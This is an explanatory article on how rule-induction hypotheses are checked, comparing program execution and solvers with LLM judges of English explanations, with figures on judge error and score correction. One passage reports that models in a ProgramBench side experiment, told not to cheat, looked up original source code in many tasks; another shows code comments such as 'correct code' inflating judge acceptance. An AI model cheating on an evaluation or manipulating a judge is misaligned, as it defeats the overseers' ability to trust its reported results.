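# Checking formal hypotheses by execution and solvers, compared with judging natural-language explanations

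## What it means to check a hypothesis about a hidden rule

Rule induction is the task of inferring a hidden general rule from particular cases. For example, a spreadsheet user types two reformatted names and expects the software to finish the column, or a researcher shows a language model a few pairs of lists and asks what operation turns the first list of each pair into the second. A proposed rule can be an English sentence, or it can be a program, a logical formula or a string-rewriting rule written in a language with fixed semantics. This choice affects how the proposal is checked. A computer can run a program and compare its outputs with the data, but a person or another model must first work out what an English sentence implies for each case.

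### The task

Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, give a definition that fits most work in the area. A hidden rule f maps an input x to an output y. The solver (in their case a language model) gets some examples of f and produces a hypothesis h. Other examples of f are held out for scoring.

Suppose the inputs are lists of numbers, and the solver sees [4, 7, 9] → 4 and [2, 8, 5] → 2. Both "select the first item" and "select the smallest item" fit these observations. Of these two rules, only "select the first item" fits a third observation, [6, 3, 8] → 6, because the smallest item there is 3.

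The output can also be a plain yes or no, as it usually is when the hypothesis is a logical formula. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2022) gives an example with four people. Alice and Bob build Lego for a living, Claire and Dave are estate agents, and Alice and Claire enjoy Lego. Only Alice is happy. The hypothesis "Lego builders are happy" wrongly predicts that Bob is happy, and "people who enjoy Lego are happy" wrongly predicts that Claire is. "Lego builders who enjoy Lego are happy" is correct for all four. In inductive logic programming, a hypothesis is complete if it and the background facts together entail every positive example, and consistent if together they entail no negative example.

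### Why text needs an interpreter

An English hypothesis h is a string of characters, so something has to turn it into a function before it can be applied to a list. Qiu and colleagues call whatever does this an interpreter, I. Then I(h) is a function, I(h)(x) is its output on the input x, and the hypothesis gets a case right when I(h)(x) equals the correct output y. They do not give the interpreter the examples that the solver saw, so it cannot infer the rule from them, and h has to contain all the information it needs.

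The language of a formal hypothesis determines how to interpret it. If h is the text of a Python function, I(h) is what Python does with that text, and two people who disagree about it can run the function to find out. If h is a formula, the semantics of the logic determine I(h). Even a short English rule can be ambiguous. "Select the first item" does not settle whether the answer for [4, 7, 9] is the number 4 or the one-item list [4], or what should happen to an empty list. In Python, `xs[0]` returns the number and raises an error on an empty list, while `xs[:1]` returns a one-item list, or an empty list if `xs` is empty. A solver that writes either expression settles both questions, perhaps without having considered them.

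Researchers who keep the hypothesis in English must therefore supply an interpreter. For list puzzles, Qiu and colleagues had a language model translate the sentence into Python, then ran the code. For a set of translation puzzles where code execution was unavailable, *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) used a second language model to apply the written rule to the test items as text. Either way, the score depends on both the hypothesis h and the interpreter I, so a bad score may come from the interpreter. Qiu and colleagues compared two interpreters on MiniSCAN, a small task of translating invented commands into sequences of actions. A grammar parser applying rules that GPT-4 had induced solved more than 80% of the tasks completely, while GPT-4 applying the same rules solved almost none.

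### Three questions

"Is the hypothesis right?" can mean at least three things. Writing h(x) for I(h)(x), they are:

1. *Fit to the observations.* Does h(x) = f(x) hold on every example the solver saw?
2. *Fit to unseen cases.* Does it hold on cases the solver did not see, or on nearly all of them?
3. *Equivalence.* Does it hold for every possible x?

A program can fit a user's examples, or even work on all her data, without necessarily being equivalent to the rule she has in mind. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) retells an exchange from an Excel help forum in which a user wanted to extract numbers such as 865-000-0000 from messy lines of text. An expert's first program took the twelve characters after the first closing bracket. It fitted the examples she had sent but failed on a row with no bracket. The second program found the first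 hyphen and counted outwards from there, but failed on a row containing the name GEDA-MARY. The third searched for three characters, a hyphen, three characters, a hyphen and four characters. It worked on her whole sheet, and she was satisfied. The expert could also have required the characters to be digits, or the first three to be 865. These would be three different functions, but they might have given the same results on every row she had. The third program may not have been equivalent to the rule she had in mind, but she didn't need it to be.

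A checker (the program that decides whether a formal hypothesis passes) needs quite different things for each of the three. For fit to the observations, it needs only the observations and a way to run h. The one complication is that some programs never stop, and no general method can tell in advance which. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, handle this in the usual way, by running every program under a time limit and treating an overrun as an error output.

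For unseen cases, the checker also needs correct outputs that the solver did not have. These can come from a stock of held-out examples or from a source that returns f(x) for any x the checker chooses. In learning theory, a request to such a source is called a membership query, one of several kinds of query that Angluin (1988) studied in *Queries and Concept Learning*. The choice of cases affects how likely the checker is to catch a wrong rule. If 95% of the lists in circulation are in ascending order, the two list rules from earlier agree on those lists, because the first item is also the smallest. The wrong rule then errs on at most 5% of inputs. If it errs on exactly 5%, it passes ten randomly drawn tests with probability 0.95 to the tenth power, about 60%. The checker would need 59 random tests to bring that probability below 5%.

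That calculation assumes the hypothesis was fixed before the tests were drawn. A solver that tries thousands of candidates on the same tests will eventually find one that passes by luck. Chan and Cotterell use a bound that allows for this. If each program is given a prior probability p(h) before N random inputs are drawn, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every program that agrees with f on all N inputs has an error rate of at most (ln(1/p(h)) + ln(1/δ))/N. For a program with a prior of one in a million, 1,000 tests and δ = 0.05, this limit is about 1.7%. The bound covers only inputs from the distribution that supplied the tests.

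Equivalence is much harder to check. If there are only finitely many inputs, the checker can try them all. If there are infinitely many, it can compare h and f on any single input by running both, but Rice's theorem (1953) rules out a general procedure for deciding whether two programs agree on every input. One common way round this is to restrict the language until comparison becomes possible. *InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses classes of string functions so simple that each function has a unique smallest description, and compares the model's answer with that description. The other common way is to search hard for a difference and accept that the search may miss one. *CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) defines success as equivalence, but approximates the check with software that takes both programs and generates inputs meant to make their outputs differ. If the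 software finds such an input, the solver receives it as a counterexample.

Both methods require f itself in a form the checker can work on, which people rarely have. Benchmark designers have it because they wrote or collected the rules. Someone reconstructing the source code of a compiled program can run the original on any input but has no readable version to compare against. A spreadsheet user can recognise the right output for a given row but may be unable to write down the rule. Exact checks of equivalence are therefore mostly possible in tests, where someone already knows the rule.

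### Extension and wording

All three questions concern what a rule does. A rule's extension is the set of cases it applies to (for a function, its input-output pairs), as opposed to its wording. A check is extensional if it looks only at whether the hypothesis gives the right outputs or labels on the cases it tries. Running a program against examples is an extensional check. It is designed to ignore wording, so two wordings of the same rule, such as "Lego builders who enjoy Lego" and "Lego enthusiasts who build it for a living", pass or fail together.

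This is mostly an advantage, because people are poor at seeing from the wording whether two rules are equivalent. Hua and colleagues give an example, apparently by accident. For strings of a's and b's, they present the rule "change a to b if the letter before it is b". They then describe what they call the same function in a longer way, as changing a to b if the two letters before it are ab or bb. The two rules differ on the string ba, where only one letter precedes the a, so the short rule gives bb and the long one leaves ba unchanged. The difference is easy to miss when reading, but a checker that ran both rules on all four two-letter strings would find it immediately.

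An extensional check compares only outputs, so if it is confined to the observed inputs, it cannot distinguish a program that computes the rule from one that looks up the answers in a stored table of those inputs.

### How a verdict can be wrong

A checker makes a false acceptance when it passes a wrong hypothesis, and a false rejection when it fails a right one. Whether a verdict is an error depends on which of the three questions it is meant to answer. For example, "Select the smallest item" fits the first two lists above, so passing it is correct if the question is fit to those observations, but a false acceptance if the question is equivalence.

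A hypothesis can fit all the observations and still be wrong, and how often this happens depends on the domain. In *Hypothesis Search*, Wang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) found that on their grid, list and string puzzles, a program that reproduced all the training examples almost always got the test items right too. In *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, Li and Ellis (2024) found that fit was less reliable for text editing. Their largest model generated a correct program for 88% of problems, but the program they returned, picked at random from those that fit the examples, was correct for only 82%. The six-point gap comes from problems where the model generated a correct program but a wrong one that also fit the examples was picked.

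False rejections have other causes. A correct but slow program can hit the time limit. A mistake in the observations will make the true rule fail, so many systems that learn logical rules don't require a perfect fit and instead try to cover as many positive and as few negative examples as possible. A checker that compares the text of two rules will reject a correct rule that is worded differently. Judge models, meaning language models that decide whether an explanation is correct, can reject correct explanations and accept incorrect ones.

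These are errors of the checker, which are easy to confuse with errors of the hypothesis. For example, *Inductive Learning of Logical Theories with LLMs* (Gandarela de Souza, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) reports false positives, meaning negative examples that a model's logical theory wrongly entails. These are errors in the theory, which the interpreter correctly detects.

People often recommend formal checks because they are deterministic, so the same input always gets the same verdict. Anyone can repeat the check, and rerunning it cannot turn a failure into a pass. But the verdict can still be wrong, and a checker with a bug will make the same mistake every time. This problem arises in *A2RBench* (2026), a method for generating reasoning puzzles automatically, when a language model writes the code for the hidden rule. If that code contains a logical error, executing it consistently produces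 wrong answers, and execution alone cannot reveal the error. Determinism can also cover only part of the process. When a model first translates an English rule into Python, only the run of the Python is repeatable, and a second translation may produce a different program and a different verdict.

### Where the idea comes from

Formal checking of induced rules is much older than language models. Sammut's *The Origins of Inductive Logic Programming* starts with experiments on how people learn categories, which Bruner, Goodnow and Austin published in 1956. In the 1960s Banerji proposed predicate logic as a language for learned concepts, and around 1970 Plotkin worked out how to compute the least general clause that covers a set of examples. Muggleton named the field in *Inductive Logic Programming* (1991). Its systems search for logical rules and test them by entailment. In the related field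 of programming by example, systems search for programs that reproduce a user's input-output pairs. Gulwani's spreadsheet system became FlashFill, which ships with Microsoft Excel and, according to Li and Ellis, has many millions of users.

Since 2023 researchers have combined these methods with language models. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write hypotheses in English, turn them into Python and revise the programs that failed on the examples. They kept the English because it helps a model find the idea, and added the code because English is ambiguous and hard to verify. On 100 tasks from ARC, a collection of grid puzzles, this raised accuracy from 17% for direct answers to 30%. Researchers soon used the same checks to evaluate models, as in Wei and colleagues' benchmark of 1,114 hidden Python functions. Some evaluations still use explanations in ordinary language. In *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026),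 a set of text games with hidden rules, a model describes the rule in its own words and a judge model scores the description from 0 to 2.

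## How natural-language explanations are judged, and how often the judge errs

Several recent benchmarks use a judge model to mark English explanations of a hidden rule as right or wrong by comparing them with the designers' statement of the rule. Using a judge model is faster and cheaper than paying people to read thousands of explanations, and its verdicts often agree well with people's. But even a moderate error rate in the judge can shift a benchmark's scores by ten points or more.

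### From a stated rule to a verdict

*HERO'S JOURNEY*, the set of text games with hidden rules, is a good example of the procedure. In one game a guardian has a class (ranger, merchant or captain) and a role (prophet, berserker or chirurgeon), and the player must bring the right weapon to defeat it. The hidden rule might be that class and role each contribute a number and the weapon's size is the sum. A ranger contributes 2 and a berserker 1, so defeating a ranger berserker takes a weapon of size 3. The model reads records of earlier successful journeys, and Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) then score its explanation in three steps:

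1. A prompt asks the model which attributes matter, what varies about the required weapon, and how the attributes determine it. The answer should be precise enough for someone who hasn't seen the records to predict the weapon for a new guardian.
2. A program puts this explanation into a second prompt, together with a reference description of the rule and a rubric. An explanation gets 2 if it has the structure of the rule right, 1 if it has the right general idea but misses something important, and 0 if the structure is wrong. The prompt includes sample answers and tells the judge to ignore differences in wording, but to mark down explanations that only list cases.
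3. The judge, Qwen3.5-27B, returns a score and a few sentences of reasons.

The printed judge prompt mentions three scoring dimensions, defines only one, and includes an instruction to give reasons for "all four". A language model still returns a score from such a prompt, whereas a program that referred to several undefined variables would crash.

In other benchmarks, the judge answers yes or no. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave models records of modified chess, poker, dice and blackjack games and had them state the rules. They then asked GPT-4o three times whether each stated rule was consistent with the true one and took the majority answer.

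*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) adapts Wason's 1960 psychology experiment, in which people discover a rule about number triples by proposing triples of their own. *FALSIFYBENCH* uses triples of words instead. A player might see three vertebrates, test other triples, and then guess that the hidden category is "animal". The model playing the game also judges the guess, in a separate call without the game's history. In that call it sees the target category and the guess, and decides whether they mean the same thing.

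Some tasks require models to find several rules at once. In *Legal Rule Induction*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) gave models five to ten Chinese court cases, with references to statutes removed, and asked for the legal rules the cases share. DeepSeek-V3 judged which of a model's rules were logically equivalent to rules on a reference list. These verdicts determine the tested model's precision (the share of its rules that are correct) and recall (the share of the reference rules it found).

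### How well judges agree with people

Zheng and colleagues checked their judge on 99 explanations, 33 for each score, which two people also rated independently with the same rubric. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Alpha was 0.795 between the two people, 0.84 between the judge and one of them, and 0.79 between the judge and the other. On this task, the judge agreed with the two people about as well as they agreed with each other.

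The judge in the legal benchmark also did well. Fan and colleagues reviewed 114 of its verdicts, three from each of 38 combinations of model and method, and found that 111 of the final conclusions (97.36%) were correct. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 93% to 99%. The reviewers also appear to have seen each verdict before deciding whether it was right, which may have made them more lenient than people labelling the rules from scratch.

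The reference list is probably a bigger source of error here than the judge. Three law graduates compiled it, and in a pilot they measured the overlap between each pair of their lists by dividing the number of rules on both lists by the number on either. The overlap was 0.87 to 0.90 for explicit rules, which come directly from statutes, but only 0.55 to 0.57 for implicit rules, which courts seem to follow although no statute states them. A model can therefore describe a real pattern in the cases and lose a mark because the pattern isn't on the list, even if the judge makes no mistakes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found 75% of the explicit rules and 43% of the implicit ones. Fan and colleagues attribute such gaps to the models' knowledge of Chinese statutes and to the fact that explicit rules hold in every case of a set, but disagreement about what belongs on the list may also explain part of the gap.

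In the word-category game, the quality of the judge depended heavily on the model. A human annotator checked one guess and one test triple from each of 100 games for each of 12 models. Most models agreed with the annotator 85% to 95% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which like Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.34 for Mistral-Small-24B's verdicts on guesses to 0.98 for GPT-5.2-Chat. Raw accuracy can hide such differences because, if 90 out of 100 guesses are wrong, a judge that rejects everything is 90% accurate but has a kappa of zero. These explanations were about the easiest a judge could get, since the hidden categories were animal, artifact, body part, food and plant.

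Bertolazzi and colleagues also tested whether the judge's errors affected players' success. In a regression over all 1,200 games, an error on either of the two checked turns had no credible effect on success, while the player's habit of testing only examples that fit its current guess had a very large effect. This is somewhat reassuring, but the error measure covers only two turns per game and combines errors with opposite effects. Wrongly rejecting a correct guess makes the player carry on, while wrongly accepting an incorrect one ends the game in the player's favour, so the effects could partly cancel out.

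Jin and colleagues support their use of GPT-4o by citing earlier work that found language models compare meanings reliably. Taking the majority of three answers helps only with some kinds of error. If each answer were wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if GPT-4o gets a particular chess rule wrong, it will probably get it wrong all three times.

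On this evidence, model judges agree well with people when the model is capable, the explanation is short, the reference is clear, and the scale is coarse. The judge then only has to recognise the rule rather than discover it.

### Stated rules and behaviour in the game

The games also let researchers compare what a model writes with how it plays. Zheng and colleagues scored play as the share of games won times an efficiency term, (n/t − 1)/(n − 1), where t is the attempt that succeeded and n is the number of attempts needed to try everything. The term is 1 for a win at the first attempt and 0 for a win at the last possible attempt.

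Across 48 combinations of model and game, the verbal scores and the playing scores had a rank correlation of 0.54. For the seven people who played, it was 0.85. Among the models, the correlation was higher in games about choosing an item (0.72) than in games about adding the right step to a procedure (0.36, which could be due to chance).

Some models' scores for play and for explanations differ widely. In a game where one role overrides the usual effect of class, Gemini 3.1 Flash scored 0.60 for play and zero for its explanations, while people averaged 0.78 for play and a perfect 1.00 for explanations. In one of the procedural games, GPT-OSS-120B scored higher for its explanations (0.42) than for play (0.03).

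A mismatch like this can occur even when the judge is right. A model can win without knowing the rule by copying a weapon it saw in the records. In one game, scores followed the success rate expected from copying more closely than they followed the amount of evidence about the rule. A model can also state a rule but fail to carry it out, and even people who had identified the rule lost points by mistyping names or walking to the wrong place. So behaviour is a useful second measurement, but we can't use it to determine how often the judge errs.

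### What judge errors do to a score

Suppose that a fraction θ of a model's explanations are really correct. The judge accepts a correct explanation with probability q1 and rejects a wrong one with probability q0. The explanations it accepts then include correct ones, which make up q1·θ of the total, and wrong ones, which make up (1 − q0)(1 − θ). The benchmark reports the sum:

expected score = q1·θ + (1 − q0)(1 − θ)

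*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers (q1 = 0.9) and rejects 70% of incorrect ones (q0 = 0.7). If this judge scores a model whose explanations are correct half the time, the expected score is 0.45 + 0.15, or 60%. If 90% are correct, it is 0.81 + 0.03, or 84%. A model that is never right still has an expected score of 30%. The judge overstates a model's accuracy when the true accuracy θ is below 75% and understates it when θ is above 75%. The two errors cancel only at that value, which is given by (1 − q0)/(2 − q0 − q1).

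The formula is equivalent to (1 − q0) + (q0 + q1 − 1)·θ. This is a straight line in θ, with a slope of 0.6 in the example, so a true gap of 40 points between two models shrinks to 24. As long as the slope is positive and the judge has the same error rates for both models, the better model still has the higher expected score.

The judge's errors matter for the main finding of Jin and colleagues, that models trained to reason at length did worse at finding unusual rules. On one special chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55% to 65%, while their reasoning counterparts scored below 25%. If the judge had the same error rates for both groups, the measured gap would be smaller than the true one. The judge could have created the gap only if its error rates differed between the groups, for example if it rejected correct explanations more often when reasoning models wrote them.

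### Correcting the score

If q0 and q1 are known, anyone can solve the formula for θ:

θ = (score + q0 − 1)/(q0 + q1 − 1)

In the example, a score of 60% becomes (0.6 − 0.3)/0.6, or 50%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

Estimating q0 and q1 requires a sample of explanations labelled by both people and the judge. The sample needs enough correct explanations to estimate q1 and enough wrong ones to estimate q0. Its proportion of correct explanations can differ from the test set's, though Lee and colleagues show that such a difference biases several other corrections. The way the sample is drawn does matter. For instance, a sample with equal numbers of explanations at each of the judge's scores shows how often explanations with the top mark deserve it, but q1 is how often explanations that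 deserve the top mark receive it.

The correction makes the estimate less certain. Suppose the example judge marks 60% of 1,000 explanations as correct, and people have labelled 200 others, half of which are correct. The variance formula in Lee and colleagues then gives a corrected accuracy of 50%, plus or minus about 10 points. The uncorrected score would have a margin of only 3 points, but it would be biased.

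Using the 200 human labels to score a random sample of the model's explanations directly would give a margin of error of about 7 points, so the benchmark would do better without this judge. If q0 and q1 are equal, both must exceed roughly 85% before a corrected judge can beat direct human scoring with the same number of labels, even if the judge scores unlimited explanations. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough for this. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. Deciding whether two statements of a rule agree is probably easier than predicting which answer people will like.

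The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates depend only on whether the explanation is correct. For example, if a judge is more likely to accept long explanations, error rates measured on one model's explanations may be wrong for another model whose explanations are longer or shorter.

### Judges of code, compared with execution

The human labels in these studies are themselves opinions. With code, one can ask a judge model whether a function is correct, then run the function to check the judge's answer. The comparison with explanations isn't exact, because a code judge typically gets a description of the task but no reference solution, which makes judging harder.

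In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had eight models judge 1,405 Java functions and 1,281 Python functions, some written by people and the rest by the same models. They treated the tests in the CoderEval benchmark as ground truth, after removing problems with visibly bad tests. An empty function passed the tests for 9 of the 230 Java problems, and a function that only returned a dummy value passed for another 17.

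GPT-4-turbo was the best judge overall. On Java, it accepted 72% of the functions that passed the tests and 50% of those that failed. On Python, it accepted 46% of the passing functions and 35% of the failing ones. Its slope in the formula was therefore 0.22 for Java and 0.11 for Python. A collection of Java functions would score 50% if none were correct and 72% if all were. Some smaller models hardly distinguished the two groups. DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, for example, accepted 82% of the passing Java functions and 79% of the failing ones.

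GPT-4-turbo is now several generations old, so these figures are a poor guide to what current models can do, but the kinds of error are still informative. The researchers examined a sample of misjudgements from all eight models by hand. They attributed 37% of the cases where a judge had accepted an incorrect function to a bug the judge missed, and 27% to an ambiguous task description. Where a judge had rejected a correct function, the most common cause, at 33%, was hallucination, in which the judge criticised statements that weren't in the code or said something was missing when it was there.

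Crupi and colleagues also computed a bias coefficient, the judge's average verdict minus the average test result, with correct scored as 1 and wrong as 0. On Java code, GPT-4-turbo's coefficient was between +0.19 and +0.35 for code written by other models, −0.47 for code written by people, and +0.41 for its own code, though the statistical test found only a negligible preference for its own code. They conclude that judges underestimate human code, perhaps because it looks less natural to them.

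The coefficients exaggerate this difference. The human-written functions are the benchmark's reference solutions, and the researchers had already removed those that failed the tests. Since all the remaining functions pass, the only mistake a judge can make is to reject one, so the coefficient cannot be positive. The −0.47 means that GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of them.

However, a real difference seems to remain. GPT-4-turbo accepted 53% of the passing functions that people wrote and 72% of all passing functions, so it must have accepted more than 72% of those that models wrote. It may be biased against human style, or models may mostly produce passing code for easy problems, where correct code is easier to recognise, while the human solutions cover the hard problems too. Either way, q1 depends on who wrote the code, so a correction based on one group would be wrong for the other.

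### Changes that should make no difference

Execution also makes it possible to change how a program looks without changing what it does. Crupi and colleagues took 332 correct functions that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had accepted and rewrote each in an equivalent form, such as by replacing a `for` loop with a `while` loop or renaming a variable. GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% of the rewritten Java functions and 36% of the Python ones. Some of these reversals may be ordinary variation between runs, since the sample contained only functions it had accepted the first time. When the researchers inserted a small bug instead, both models rejected at least 88% of the functions, though part of this may be a general tendency to reject altered code.

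Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested six superficial changes more systematically. They collected solutions to programming-contest problems in five languages, with 200 correct and 200 incorrect solutions in each. These are GPT-4o's results for Python, with a last column calculated from the other two:

| Change to the program | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs rejected | Score if half are correct |
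|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 63.1% | 61% |
| Comment saying "correct code" | 92.2% | 51.0% | 71% |
| Comment suggesting an expert author | 84.6% | 60.8% | 62% |
| Comment suggesting a beginner | 79.6% | 71.0% | 54% |
| Comment misdescribing the task | 60.5% | 82.5% | 39% |
| Random letters as variable names | 87.3% | 55.4% | 66% |
| Extra function that is never used | 77.7% | 67.2% | 55% |

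The same programs, half of them correct, could thus score anywhere from 39% to 71%. The changes mostly affected how readily GPT-4o accepted a program. Its ability to tell correct programs from wrong ones, measured by the slope q0 + q1 − 1, fell only from 0.48 to 0.43 with either the "correct code" comment or the misleading description. The other judges were vulnerable too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 85% of the wrong Java programs without the "correct code" comment and 66% with it. Asking the judges to write test cases before giving a verdict did not solve the problem. Running the tests would have, because comments don't affect how a program runs.

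The wording of the judge's prompt can have similar effects. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) had a judge choose the better of two candidates, and added cues to the prompt without changing the code. Cues favouring one candidate raised accuracy when that candidate was the right one and often lowered it a great deal when it wasn't. When a GPT-based judge compared unit tests, a distraction in the prompt reduced its accuracy from 77.46% to 62.51%. In some settings the effects were large enough to change the ranking of the models under evaluation. Zhao and colleagues recommend swapping the order of the candidates, trying controlled variations of the prompt, and reporting how much the results change.

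By contrast, Crupi and colleagues found that their choice of prompt mattered little. They tried four prompts, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and GPT-4-turbo's kappa on Java stayed between 0.15 and 0.21. None of the prompts hinted at an answer, though.

A judge may also fail to give any verdict. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, one general-purpose Qwen model answered in the required format only about 44% of the time. Benchmark designers have to choose how to score the other responses, and counting them as rejections lowers q1.

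### One explanation, several rules

Some verdicts are doubtful because the explanation is too vague to be right or wrong. In the game where one role overrides class, the hidden rule is that rangers require a standard weapon, merchants a long one and captains a colossal one, but a chirurgeon of any class requires a great one. A model might write: "Class determines the weapon, but one particular role always needs the same weapon." This is true, but it doesn't name the role or specify which weapon goes with each class. With three possible roles and 24 ways to assign the four sizes to the three classes and the exception, the sentence fits 72 different rules.

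The reference description that Zheng and colleagues give their judge is just as general. It states that class sets a default and that one role overrides it, but it omits the values. The judge doesn't see the records of play either, so an explanation that names the wrong role, or swaps the weapons of rangers and captains, could get full marks for having the right structure. The two human raters used the same rubric, so their agreement with the judge can't show whether this happens. The rubric may be reasonable for a benchmark that measures play separately, but a score of 2 means only that the model found the form of the rule.

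A reference can also be ambiguous. One of the special chess rules in the study by Jin and colleagues has a piece move in a straight line for any number of squares and then shift diagonally by one. It is unclear whether the straight part may run diagonally, like a bishop's move, or whether "any number" includes zero, which would let the piece move a single square diagonally. If a model writes "it moves like a rook and then takes one diagonal step", the judge has to decide whether the straight part may be diagonal before it can answer, and readers will know what it decided only if its reasons mention it.

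Judges who can see the reference are probably more generous to vague explanations, because they can fill the gaps with the right details. A second model that applies the written rule to new cases without seeing the reference can't do this, but it may still guess correctly what the explanation leaves out. By contrast, a Python function for the weapon game has to return a definite answer for a ranger chirurgeon, and running it shows whether that answer is "great".

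## Running a program against examples and against the hidden function

A checker tests a hypothesis written as a program by running it on some inputs and comparing the results with the hidden rule's outputs. No one has to interpret the program, but the checker's designer has to decide how to treat crashes, endless loops and randomness, and those decisions can change the verdict. The choice of inputs often matters more. In the CodeARC benchmark, about 42% of the programs that fitted ten examples failed when software searched for inputs that would make them produce wrong outputs.

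### From generated code to a verdict

A language model may write a program that deletes files or fills up memory, so checkers usually run its code in a container, a sealed-off environment with its own files. Isolation also stops the model from looking up the answer. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) asked models to rebuild 200 existing programs, including the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg. The models got each program's documentation and a copy they could run but not read. In a side experiment, the researchers allowed internet access and told the models not to cheat. A panel of nine judge models flagged violations, mostly looking up the source code, in 20% to 36% of tasks for three of the four models tested. But the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of those models' tasks, so Yang and colleagues decided that blocking the internet was better than relying on detecting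 cheating.

The checker also needs a definition of "the same output". In Python, `1 == 1.0` is true although the two numbers print differently. If the right answer is 1 and a program returns 1.0, a checker that compares values accepts it, but one that compares printed text rejects it. For whole programs, Yang and colleagues compare things like printed text, exit codes and the files a program creates, but ignore speed and memory use.

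It is harder to judge a program fairly on inputs that make the hidden function raise an error. In an example from Wei and colleagues, the hidden function checks whether all the items in a list are distinct. A model wrote a program that compares every pair of items, and it fitted all 20 examples the model had seen. The checker rejected the program because of the list [1, 2, 3, 4, [5, 6], [5, 6]]. The hidden function raises an error on this list, presumably because it turns the list into a set, and a Python set cannot contain lists. The model's program returned False, which is arguably the better answer, since [5, 6] appears twice. The model then rewrote its program to use a set, and the checker accepted it.

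Someone replacing an old program may want its errors reproduced, but someone who just wants to find duplicates doesn't. A checker can also ignore cases where the original's output has no meaning. *ChiProgramBench* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for circuits that models must rebuild after experimenting with the pins of a hidden original. It compares a data bit only if the bit has a definite value and the original circuit signals that its data are valid.

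Time limits can also hide a difference between a program and the hidden function. Chan and Cotterell treat a timeout as an error, so a program that loops forever on some input is counted as agreeing with a hidden function that crashes on it.

Random behaviour can make a correct program fail. If the hidden function simulates a fair coin, a perfect copy agrees with it on only half of all flips and has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching ten in a row. Fixing the random seed helps only if both programs use their random numbers in the same order. Yang and colleagues discard any test that the original program doesn't pass every time, while Chan and Cotterell assume programs are deterministic. For inherently random tasks, Wang and colleagues suggest scoring by something other than an exact match.

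### From English hypotheses to Python

Wang and colleagues' *Hypothesis Search* is an early example of the whole pipeline with a language model. For each grid puzzle from ARC, GPT-4 wrote 64 hypotheses in English, condensed them into eight, and wrote eight Python programs for each of those. A checker ran the programs on the puzzle's training examples. If none reproduced every example, GPT-4 revised them for up to three rounds, and then the checker chose the program that reproduced the most examples.

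The researchers also tried leaving out parts of the pipeline, or having people do them:

| Method | Puzzles solved, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 gives the answer directly | 17 |
| GPT-4 applies an English rule itself, without code | 19 |
| GPT-4 writes programs without English hypotheses | 23 |
| GPT-4 writes hypotheses, then programs | 30 |
| A person picks the best of GPT-4's hypotheses, then GPT-4 writes programs | 33 |
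| People write the hypotheses, then GPT-4 writes programs | 45 |

GPT-4 solved 19% of the puzzles by applying the rules itself (second row), whether it or a person had written the rules. It solved 45% by turning the human-written rules into Python. Some of this gap comes from having several attempts, because the checker could discard programs that failed on the examples. Without revision rounds, GPT-4 still solved 38% with Python, though this was using the best of eight programs.

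Some correct hypotheses are rejected because of errors in translating them into code. For 49 of the puzzles, people found a correct hypothesis among GPT-4's 64, but GPT-4 produced a correct program for only 33 of these puzzles. In one case, a person wrote a rule about a "color pattern on the left side", which GPT-4 interpreted as the first three columns. GPT-4's own hypothesis, which mentioned a 3×3 coloured square, led to a working program.

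Programs that fitted all of a puzzle's examples failed on the test grid only once, probably because ARC outputs contain so much information. A grid can have up to 900 cells in ten colours, so a wrong program is unlikely to reproduce several grids by luck. By contrast, ten yes-or-no answers have only 1,024 possible combinations, and many wrong programs will produce the right combination.

The pipeline also depends on correct examples. GPT-4's programs reproduced every example in 84 of 89 text-editing tasks, and three of the other five tasks had mistakes in their examples. The tasks had no held-out cases, so the score measures only how well the programs fit the examples.

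### Three strengths of test

Suppose the hidden function checks whether a year is a leap year. A year counts if it is divisible by 4, except that years divisible by 100 count only if they are also divisible by 400. Given a few recent years as examples, a model writes `year % 4 == 0`, which ignores the exception for years divisible by 100.

The weakest test is to run this program on the years the model saw, and the program passes. A stronger test uses held-out years that the designers fixed in advance. If these all fall between 1901 and 2099, the program passes again, because the program and the hidden function agree on every year in that range. The designers would catch the mistake only if they had included a year like 1900.

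Differential testing, which searches for an input on which the two programs differ, is stronger still because its tests depend on the candidate. For example, the software could detect that the hidden function treats multiples of 100 specially and test some. Wei and colleagues used two such tools. Pynguin generates unit tests for Python code, while Mokav has a language model propose inputs and uses the results of running them to guide further attempts.

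Fixed tests can still be good if their designers put in enough work. For *ProgramBench*, a model explored each original program and its source code, wrote tests, and kept adding more to reach lines of code that no test had yet run. This produced 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program. In a sample of 100 programs, the tests ran 79.7% of the lines on average. But line coverage is a limited measure. If the leap-year function is written on one line, a test of the year 2024 covers all of it without checking how it handles century years such as 1900.

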